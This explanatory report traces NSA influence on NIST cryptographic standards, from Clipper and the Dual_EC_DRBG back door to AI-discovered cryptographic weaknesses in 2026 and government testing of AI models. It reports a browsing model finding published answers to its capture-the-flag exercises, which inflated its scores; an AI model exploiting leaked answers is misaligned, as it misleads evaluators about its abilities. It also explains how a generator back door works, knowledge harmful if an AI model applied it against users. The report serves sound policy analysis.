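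In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its articles and conferences on cryptography might break the export rules for weapons, which also covered technical information about ciphers. Meyer wrote as a member of the society and did not mention his employer, and the NSA denied having prompted him. No court had ruled that publication was illegal, but MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper while its lawyers considered the problem. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work for them on the advice of Stanford's lawyers.

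The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government keep patent applications secret on national security grounds. The NSA has obtained secrecy orders for cryptographic equipment and algorithms, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a 1994 report for Congress. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order for a cipher device, and a group of inventors in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. They protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within the year.

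Admiral Inman then made the agency's case in public, which NSA directors rarely did. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that open research could reveal weaknesses in American ciphers and help foreign governments protect their messages. He wanted a law to restrict a small core of sensitive work. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group of academics and an NSA representative. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought any restraint would harm research.

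Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the scheme. The NSA seldom objected, and academic cryptography kept growing. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. A copy sent out for review reached John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Voluntary review let the NSA see some research early without a fight over a new law, but the agency could not stop a paper if anyone with a copy refused to cooperate.

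### The 1984 directive

On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers, with authority to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments". This authority also covered unclassified government information whose loss could harm national security, under the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984).

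The National Bureau of Standards could still issue computer security standards, but only those approved by a steering group of senior officials on which its parent, the Commerce Department, had no seat. Commerce did sit on a lower committee that wrote the operating policies, but 12 of that committee's 22 voting members came from defence and intelligence agencies, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). An NSA official, Clinton Brooks, later wrote in an internal memorandum that the NSA had "engineered" the directive. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, obtained the memorandum through a request and quotes it in its own *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

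The administration was responding to weak computer security at civilian agencies. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies. Only five had at least one physical, one technical and one administrative safeguard, and only two had adequate training. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who chaired the policy committee, argued that the NSA had the experience to fix this. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step for protecting information that affected national security.

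The objections grew in October 1986, when the national security adviser issued a policy on "sensitive, but unclassified" information. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986) included anything that could harm "other Federal Government interests", whether economic, financial, industrial or agricultural. Each agency would decide which of its own information qualified, but Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered all data anyone would spend money on.

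Companies that sold access to databases feared that the NSA would restrict information that was already public. The president of one of them, Mead Data Central, pointed out that a document does not become more sensitive when someone types it into a computer. The American Civil Liberties Union and the engineers' institute also objected. Banks relied on the Data Encryption Standard to protect money transfers, and they complained because the NSA had announced that it would not recertify the cipher after 1988 and wanted to replace it with secret ones. Representative Dan Glickman, who sponsored the bill to give the work to the Bureau, criticized the White House for making a broad civilian policy by national security directive, without the public notice that an ordinary regulation requires.

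Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the 1986 policy in March 1987 after negotiations with Congress. But the 1984 directive remained in force, and the House committees went ahead with Glickman's bill.

### The Computer Security Act

The NSA's director, General William Odom, warned the House committee that two agencies would duplicate each other's work, one for civilian computers and one for the military's. His concern was fair because a bank, a tax office and an army depot might all use the same commercial machine. Kammer, who supported the bill, conceded that the NSA had technical skills the Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption devices to both the military and private customers, thought the NSA was more methodical.

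Congress still chose the Bureau. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the House Committee on Government Operations thought the Defense Department naturally tended to restrict information and so would find it almost impossible to balance secrecy against free exchange. The committee also rejected proposals that would have forced the Bureau to use the NSA's technical guidelines. Its members apparently thought civilian judgment was worth duplicated work and some loss of expertise.

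Reagan signed the law on January 8, 1988. Under U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), the Bureau developed the standards for sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers, and the Secretary of Commerce issued them. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines where it judged them suitable for civilian needs. The president could reject or change a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two congressional committees and the public. The law did not cover classified systems or most military ones. In 1990 a new directive limited the NSA director's role as national manager to national security systems.

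NIST did get more money after the law passed, but from a very low base. The Office of Technology Assessment published these figures for its computer security work:

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Payments from other agencies, mainly Defense | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $1.1 million | $0.4 million | 16 |
| 1989 | $2.7 million | $0.8 million | 33 |
| 1992 | $3.4 million | $2.3 million | 35 |
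| 1994 | $4.4 million | $2.0 million | 38 (estimate) |

The NSA's budget was secret, so it can't be compared exactly with NIST's, but in 1992 other agencies, chiefly the Defense Department, supplied 40% of NIST's computer security money. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) concluded that NIST lacked both the resources and the independence from the NSA to lead civilian computer security, and proposed a private non-profit body instead. Congress did not create one. NIST remained short of money, and FCW's *Budget puts squeeze on computer security research* (2004) reported that budget limits had forced it to hand the NSA a product-certification programme that the two agencies had run together.

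The law had a modest effect on the security of agencies' computers. It required agencies to write security plans and send them to NIST and the NSA for comment. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) found that 50 of 85 agencies had submitted all of their plans by the deadline. The law required agencies to revise the plans every year "as necessary", but the Office of Technology Assessment heard repeatedly that agencies followed the letter of the law more than its intent.

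### The memorandum of 1989

In March 1989 the directors of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the Act. It created a technical working group with three members from each agency. Before NIST disclosed any plans for new techniques to protect sensitive information, the group had to review them for consistency with national security. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce or, through the National Security Council, to the president. NIST could take no action on the matter until the disagreement was settled.

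The memorandum in effect let the NSA object earlier and less visibly. Suppose NIST wanted to adopt a cipher that the NSA disliked. Under the Act, Commerce could issue the standard, and the NSA would have to persuade the president to overrule it publicly. Under the memorandum, the NSA's members could withhold agreement before anyone outside knew of the proposal, and Commerce might have to appeal to the president just to continue. Congress had given the military a similar right of appeal over atomic energy by law in 1946, but the agencies made this arrangement themselves.

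In May 1989, Milton Socolar of the GAO told a House subcommittee that the memorandum gave the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended (Socolar, 1989, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*). NIST had also agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without further evaluation. NIST officials replied that the group set up under the memorandum would review only research proposals and had no power to approve standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still badly delay a project that NIST thought worthwhile. He acknowledged that a determined Commerce Secretary might keep control despite the memorandum's terms.

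The NSA had a serious argument for early review. Publishing a proposed cipher for comment reveals how it works, so a presidential veto at the end of the process would come too late to keep the technique from foreign governments. Officials at both agencies also took the fact that nobody had ever used the Act's formal appeal as proof of a good relationship, but this is weak evidence because the working group existed to settle disagreements before they reached that stage.

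The federal standard for digital signatures better shows who had influence. A digital signature lets the recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The Bureau had invited proposals for public-key ciphers in 1982 and dropped the project at the NSA's request, according to a GAO investigation that the Office of Technology Assessment cites. When the two agencies resumed work in 1989, NIST's members of the working group preferred RSA, which can both sign and encrypt messages. The group ended up with a method developed with NSA funding that could only sign. NIST also wanted a royalty-free standard, and RSA was patented, so the NSA's preference was not the only reason for the choice. The NSA maintained that NIST's management had agreed with it all along and that the released minutes gave an incomplete picture.

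NIST published the proposal in 1991, and critics found the method too weak. The agencies responded by raising the maximum key size from 512 to 1,024 bits before issuing the standard in 1994. Public comment therefore improved the standard, but the NSA had helped choose the proposal before the public saw it.

### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip on April 16, 1993. AT&T was about to sell a telephone attachment that encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) feared that it would make wiretaps useless. The Clipper chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, which has about 17 million times as many possible values as the Data Encryption Standard's 56-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government kept copies of keys so that it could decrypt calls when the law allowed.

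Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. Officials split the key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to an office in the Treasury Department. In effect, one part was a random string of bits and the other marked where the true key differed from it, so neither part alone revealed anything about the key.

When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a session key for that call. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its permanent key and added its serial number. It then encrypted both with a key that was the same in every chip and sent the resulting access field at the start of the call. An investigator with a wiretap order could use this common key to read the serial number, then ask both agencies for their parts of the permanent key. By combining the parts, the investigator could recover the session key and listen. The permanent key would also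 open other calls from that phone, so a user had to trust the government to stop when the order expired.

The FBI and the NSA thought this was a reasonable compromise. Officials still needed legal authority to tap a phone, and users got a much stronger cipher than the old standard. The NSA's director, Admiral McConnell, told Congress that his agency had only advised NIST and the FBI on how to spread good encryption while preserving lawful wiretaps. Brooks argued that the American plan gave citizens very good privacy, while other governments were simply restricting encryption. Kammer, by then NIST's deputy director, saw no reason to ignore the world's leading experts on ciphers, and the Act did tell NIST to use the NSA's advice.

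Critics replied that because the scheme was voluntary, criminals could buy other products. It would catch mainly careless people unless the government later banned the alternatives. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the U.S. government held. Because Skipjack was secret, it could be used only in tamper-resistant chips, not in ordinary software. Diffie told Congress that a Defense Department agency now seemed to effectively control a Commerce Department standard. He suggested publishing Skipjack and dropping the escrow, which would have given the public a good successor to the Data Encryption Standard.

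NIST asked for comments on the standard and got a hostile response. Five industry organizations and 200 individuals wanted guarantees that it was not a first step toward banning other encryption, according to NIST (1994). NIST answered that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose a law to limit encryption. It issued the standard in February 1994. By then the government expected running the two escrow offices to cost about $16 million a year, more than three times NIST's whole appropriation for computer security.

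In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could evade the escrow. The receiving chip checked that the access field was valid, but the check was so short that a computer could try random fields until one passed. Two people could then use Skipjack at full strength, and an investigator would get nothing useful from the field. The search was too slow for most telephone calls but practical for stored messages. The NSA acknowledged the problem but doubted that many people would bother to exploit it.

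Blaze had found a fault in the escrow system, not in its cipher, Skipjack. The government had invited five outside cryptographers to study Skipjack in 1993, and they found no shortcut for breaking it. Others found no practical one after the NSA published the cipher in 1998. As with the Data Encryption Standard, the NSA had designed a sound cipher in secret. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought a more open inspection would have allowed the agencies to deal with the access field before it made headlines.

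The government was the main customer for Clipper phones. In July 1994 Vice President Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration would explore other forms of key escrow, and by 1996 officials were promoting versions in which private companies could hold the keys. The 1987 Act had not prevented NIST from adopting the NSA's design over strong public objections. Clipper failed because buyers were free to refuse the standard.

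### Export controls

The government had more power over sales abroad. In the early 1990s it treated most strong encryption as a weapon, so a company needed a State Department licence to export it. The NSA reviewed each product, and the detailed criteria were generally classified. In practice, companies could readily export mass-market software only with keys of about 40 bits. The machine that broke the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard in 1998 could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a program, so American customers often got the weak one too.

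McConnell defended the controls because the NSA's intelligence work depended on reading foreign communications. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that the controls might have substantially slowed the spread of cryptography to adversaries, but found little unclassified evidence of how well they worked. The software industry had collected encryption products from Australia, Finland and Israel to show that foreign buyers could get encryption elsewhere. Cantwell introduced a bill to ease the rules for mass-market software. In 1994 the House Intelligence Committee replaced the relevant section with a request for a study.

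Congress had also asked the National Research Council for a broader review, which appeared in May 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Most of the committee's members had received secret briefings, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without classified information. The committee thought the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the costs to intelligence and police work. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government relax export controls gradually and gain experience with key escrow before promoting it aggressively.

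In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the State Department's weapons list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export from the end of December. The move to a civilian department changed little at first. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover keys. The Defense Department kept its role in reviewing licences, and the Justice Department, the FBI's parent, gained one.

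The larger change came in January 2000, after years of pressure from industry and Congress and a series of lawsuits over publishing cipher programs. Companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. The NSA still took part in those reviews.

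## Can a civilian standards body rely on the NSA and stay independent?

NIST can use the NSA's advice and stay independent only if its own staff or outside experts can check that advice. When NIST replaced the Data Encryption Standard, it held an open contest in which the NSA was one reviewer among many, and cryptographers around the world trusted the winner. A few years later it took a random-number generator from the NSA that nobody at NIST was equipped to judge, and the generator very probably had a back door. In December 2026 outsiders again had to take a finding about cryptography on trust, because two AI companies that had found weaknesses in systems already in use consulted the government and then told the public almost nothing about them.

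### The Advanced Encryption Standard

In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher that supported keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Designers had to publish their ciphers in full, explain their choices and give up royalties if they won. Fifteen ciphers qualified, and NIST asked everyone, including rival designers, to attack them. At the first conference, in 1998, cryptographers quickly found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta. NIST cut the field to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which had also come first in a poll of attendees at the last conference. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

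The NSA examined the five AES finalists and told NIST that all of them were secure enough for unclassified government data. It could have kept quiet about a weakness, since NIST couldn't use a contest to force a reviewer to share what it knew. But in 2003 the government approved AES for classified information, up to top secret with the longer keys. The approval was good evidence that the agency trusted the cipher, because foreign codebreakers might have found any mathematical weakness the NSA had found. Ten years after the standard appeared, the best published attack on the full cipher was only about four times as fast as trying every key.

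In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, called the contest a prime example of an open process. Steven Lipner of Microsoft noted in the same review that NIST had left the contest out of its briefings, partly because it had caused no controversy. The main drawback was that the contest took almost five years. NIST (2015) acknowledges that such competitions are long and use a lot of resources.

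### A generator with a secret number

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, but computers follow fixed rules. Programs therefore use a generator, which stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

In 2006 NIST published a guideline with four random number generators. NIST had contributed two and the NSA the other two, including Dual_EC_DRBG. This generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding r copies of a point Q gives the point rQ. A computer can do this quickly even if r is enormous, but nobody had a practical way to find r from Q and rQ.

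The guideline fixed two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator starts with a secret number, its state, and repeats three steps:

1. It multiplies P by the state and takes the first coordinate of the resulting point as a new number, r.
2. It multiplies Q by r, takes the first coordinate of that point, drops the leading 16 bits and outputs the rest.
3. It multiplies P by r, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the next state.

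An eavesdropper who sees the output of step 2 has most of the first coordinate of rQ. To predict the next output, the eavesdropper needs rP, which normally stays hidden. But if whoever chose the two points knew a number e such that P equals eQ, multiplying rQ by e would give rP. If e were 7 and r were 5, for example, the eavesdropper would multiply 5Q by 7 to get 35Q, which is the same point as 5P.

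The 16 missing bits have only 65,536 possible values, and about half of these don't correspond to any point on the curve. The holder of e can try the rest and see which one predicts the next few bits. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough for this. Programs often send that many random bytes openly when they set up a secure connection, and then use the same generator to make the secret key.

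Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that any two such points, P and Q, are related by some number e. Somebody may know e and therefore have a back door, and nobody can rule this out by studying P and Q. Outsiders could eventually check the S-boxes of the Data Encryption Standard against IBM's design rules, but Dual_EC_DRBG would look the same with or without a back door.

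### Warnings before 2013

The generator first went through X9, a private financial standards group in which NIST and the NSA both took part. In 2005, members of the group raised the possibility of a back door. NIST and X9 responded by adding a method for generating other points, but they still recommended the original ones. NIST certified only products that included those original points. NIST staff later explained that they had thought a back door unlikely and that the Defense Department was already using the generator. The department's use was poor evidence of safety, because a back door that only the NSA could open would not have exposed the department to foreign spies.

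In 2006 researchers found another fault, a slight bias in the output. NIST could have corrected it by discarding more bits from each number. Each extra bit discarded would also have doubled the guesses that the holder of e had to make, so discarding enough would have closed any back door. The NSA said the correction was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented their warning at a cryptography conference in August 2007. That autumn the security expert Bruce Schneier brought it to a wider audience, writing in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had no plans to withdraw the generator because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers.

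Many cryptographers avoided Dual_EC_DRBG from then on, but more than 50 certified products included it. The security company RSA had made it the default in some versions of BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their own software.

### The 2013 disclosures and the review

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One document described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. RSA gave its customers the same advice on September 19, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST removed the generator from its draft guideline in April 2014.

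NIST also asked its Visiting Committee to review how it made cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven outside experts, who wrote separate reports because federal rules on advisory bodies did not let them issue a joint one. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the fullest account of what had gone wrong. At the time, NIST had nobody on staff with expertise in elliptic curves. Its cryptographers, short of time, concentrated on the generators they understood and deferred to the NSA on Dual_EC_DRBG. A NIST employee told the panel that NIST had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to include a generator that could have one.

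NIST could have easily removed the doubt by choosing new points at random in a public ceremony. The NSA told NIST only that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, and Lipner saw no clear justification for that secrecy. Speaking for NIST at a cryptography conference that summer, Kelsey (2014) conceded in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* that NIST had had many reasons to reject or modify the generator.

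The reviewers disagreed about the NSA's intentions. Felten thought it highly likely that the agency had created a back door, while Lipner found no clear sign that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the generator. *Dual EC* (2015), a history of the affair, is harsher than either and refers to the NSA's "control over NIST". No public document proves that the NSA kept the number e. But an innocent explanation has to account for the fact that the agency had a programme for weakening standards, supplied the points and argued against a correction that would have closed the back door.

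A back door can also help people other than its designer. In 2015 Juniper Networks, a firewall maker, disclosed that someone had tampered with its software. Outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. Felten had warned in 2014 that anyone who could replace the points in a product could create their own back door.

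The panel had similar doubts about 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures. A public procedure turns a starting number, or seed, into a curve, but the NSA had supplied the seeds. If the agency secretly knew of a weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds. Nobody has published evidence that it did, and NIST knew of no attack on the curves. But this suspicion would not have arisen if NIST had picked the seeds itself in public.

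NIST could not stop consulting the NSA because the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 requires it to, as NIST noted when it announced the review's results. Representative Alan Grayson had proposed removing that requirement. The NSA had also given NIST valuable advice, which strengthened the S-boxes of the Data Encryption Standard and corrected a flaw in the Secure Hash Algorithm, which produces short fingerprints of messages. The committee recommended that NIST keep seeking this advice but hire enough experts to recognize when to reject it. According to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), the affair had called into doubt NIST's standing as an independent scientific agency.

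In its reply of February 2015, NIST promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. Some of the NSA's earlier comments had never entered the public record. NIST put an extra $6 million into cryptography and related work, and it set up an appeals process for complaints that it had not followed its own procedures. It also proposed withdrawing the standard behind the Clipper chip, which it had issued more than twenty years earlier.

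NIST said it was reviewing its memorandum with the NSA. A 2010 version had already dropped the 1989 rule that, when the two agencies disagreed, NIST could not act until they settled the matter. The joint working group still had to review new techniques before NIST published them. NIST's changes made the NSA's influence easier to see, but the NSA kept its early access.

### Simon and Speck

In June 2013, a few months before the disclosures about Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for sensors and other devices with little computing power. The agency then proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Delegates from several countries objected, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, and some of them cited Dual_EC_DRBG.

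In 2017 the NSA dropped all but the strongest versions, but in April 2018 the delegates rejected those too. By then academics had studied the ciphers for almost five years without finding a practical attack on the full versions. The ciphers also have very simple designs, with little room to hide a secret number. The NSA's reputation was one obstacle, and critics also complained that it had been slow to explain its design choices. But the NSA had not explained its changes to the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s either, and that cipher had spread around the world. The delegates' decision did not keep the ciphers out of all ISO standards, and another ISO committee adopted both families for radio tags later in 2018.

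NIST held an open contest for the same kind of cipher. In 2023 it chose Ascon, designed by a team that began its work at Graz University of Technology in Austria.

### The post-quantum contest

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet connections. In December 2016 NIST called for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and again asked the public to test them. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round. Outside researchers eliminated many, some of them very late in the process. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST issued the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for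 signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

The best-known critic is Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design several of the submissions. He sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA, and argued that it had disclosed too little about the agency's role. In 2023 he also accused NIST of overestimating the security of the smallest version of ML-KEM. NIST disagreed with his calculation, and the NSA has said that the new standards contain no back doors. Other cryptographers can check the calculation, but they have no way to verify what the two agencies said to each other in private.

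Another dispute is about hybrids, which combine an old method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. Bernstein wants hybrids in case the new methods fail. The NSA doesn't require them for national security systems, because it trusts the new standards and thinks hybrids add complexity. Both arguments are reasonable, but the NSA's history makes critics suspicious when it recommends fewer layers of protection.

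The public checking continued in November 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. It had shown its results two weeks earlier to outside cryptographers, who released the Cryptography Incident Review Group's (CIRG) *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on November 30. CIRG calculated that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM with the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. The next day Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the attack did not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards and using hybrids, and urged NIST to standardize more methods based on different kinds of mathematics in case someone improves the attack.

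### The secret weaknesses of December 2026

Two days after CIRG's assessment, the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It did not describe the discoveries, and many people wondered whether the NSA meant Anthropic's lattice results.

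Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters on December 3 that the new encryption threat was separate from Anthropic's research. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, and he did not expect that criminals could exploit the weakness. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret to the NSA. His confirmation adds a second government's technical judgment, but he gave outsiders no evidence to check.

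In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact timing, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat. Both planned to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years early.

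The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had been discussing the problem with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told both the NSA and CAISI about their progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this research, and it was unclear whether all of them did. He names no sources for the request.

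On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But DiMolfetta reported the same day that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial and VandeHei's report could both be true, because the government could ask for a halt to one line of research without slowing AI in general.

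There is a good argument for such a pause. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and foreign governments are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Organizations need time to replace their cryptography, and some devices can't be updated at all. The companies counter in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. CIRG had also asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them, and a pause would leave cryptographers without that information.

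Such a request might work better now than voluntary review of academic papers did in the 1980s, because only a few companies have the models that found these weaknesses, and those companies depend on the government's goodwill.

The NSA's public advice is some evidence that it put its defensive mission first in this case, since it can't exploit the weaknesses against anyone who switches. But outsiders can't tell how long the agency knew about the weaknesses before it warned the public, or whether it exploited them in the meantime.

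### Where the comparison with AI ends

Anyone can recheck a published cipher. Biham and Shamir did not need permission to analyse the Data Encryption Standard, and Shumow and Ferguson worked from equations that NIST had published. An unreleased AI model is available only to its developer and the developer's chosen partners, so outsiders cannot recheck an evaluator's results. They can rerun tests on open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, but the most capable American models are closed.

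A successful attack on a cipher is also easier to verify than a dangerous ability in a model. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found a key in 1998, anyone could use that key to decrypt the test message. To confirm that a model can take over a company's network, another tester needs the model, the simulated network and a similar computing budget. It is even harder to interpret a test in which the model doesn't show the ability, because the team may have had too little time or given the model poor instructions. Cryptographers trust AES because many skilled people tried to break it over many years.

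NIST could not easily run similar contests for AI. Publishing a cipher lets more people look for flaws and doesn't make a sound cipher weaker, whereas publishing a set of AI tests can spoil them. The post-quantum contest also took almost eight years to produce its first standards, and the government gets 30 days with a covered model.

The weaknesses of December 2026 are secret, but other researchers can study the algorithms that contain them, so someone may rediscover them and check the official account. Outsiders have no access to an unreleased model or the classified test, so if the NSA's director wrongly decides that the model falls below the threshold for hacking ability, they may learn of the mistake only after the model is released.

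## What can each kind of agency test that the other cannot?

The NSA can test models against classified networks, and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories can ask models realistic questions about building a nuclear bomb. CAISI needs help from those agencies to do either. CAISI is better placed to test for dangers where most of the knowledge is public, such as chemical and biological weapons, and to let outside scientists improve its methods. But it has only $10 million a year and no permanent director. The government's new classified benchmark measures only hacking.

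| Risk | Knowledge | Clearances | Facilities and computing | Who has most of this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | How real attacks and defences work | For tests on secret networks or with secret methods | Simulated networks; computing for long attempts | The NSA, AI companies, AISI |
| Nuclear weapons | Bomb design | For almost any realistic question | Secure rooms; classified computers that can run the model | The Energy Department and its weapons laboratories |
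| Biological and chemical weapons | Practical laboratory skill | For some threats | Laboratories and expert volunteers | Universities, biosecurity groups, health agencies, national laboratories |
| Loss of control | How AI agents behave and are trained | Rarely | Isolated computers; many long trial runs | AI companies and independent research groups |

### Hacking

A good hacking test needs problems that the model has not seen before. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* reports that a model from early 2025, which could browse the internet, sometimes found published solutions to its capture-the-flag exercises. It succeeded in 56.8% of its attempts at college-level exercises, but in 39% once OpenAI excluded the attempts in which it had found hints or answers online. An evaluator can avoid this problem by writing new exercises and keeping them offline, which requires secrecy but no security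 clearances.

Only cleared staff can test a model on the government's secret networks. In June 2026, an unnamed US official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had done this with Mythos (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing, where he cited the NSA's director as saying that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA declined to comment. The difference between the two accounts matters because finding a flaw can be much easier than exploiting it.

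The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so its staff know which techniques work against defended systems. This helps them judge whether a model has used a new technique or a known one. Even Budd, who wrote to defend CAISI's public research, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class".

But the classified programme leaves out open-weight models, which attackers can easily get. The White House told developers this in August, Defense One reported. CAISI does test open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The NSA may study them too, but the order's process does not have it make official findings about them.

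CISA should be able to contribute knowledge of hospitals, power grids and other civilian targets. But the administration has cut a third of its staff, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, according to the Brennan Center. CISA may therefore have few people to spare for the classified benchmark.

### Nuclear weapons

Much of what a tester would want to ask about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, which is legally secret from the moment someone creates it. To find out whether a model can help with a difficult step in building a bomb, the tester has to ask about that step, and the question may reveal that the step matters. An uncleared tester could write questions from published books but often couldn't tell whether the model's answers were right, and a cleared colleague who confirmed an answer might be disclosing a secret.

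OpenAI ran into this limit when it tested its o1 model in 2024. The company used no classified information or Restricted Data, and acknowledged that it therefore could not properly assess certain steps in weapons development. It believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but said that a comprehensive test would require the Energy Department's involvement.

Anthropic had begun working with that department in April 2024, through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees the weapons laboratories. In *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Axios doubted whether such partnerships would survive the change of president that winter, but this one did. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure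 environment to see what the models would reveal. The two organizations then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones.

The NNSA and Anthropic had to build the classifier without exchanging their secrets. The NNSA listed warning signs that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier. Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones from examples the NNSA supplied. It ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made corrections, and they repeated the process.

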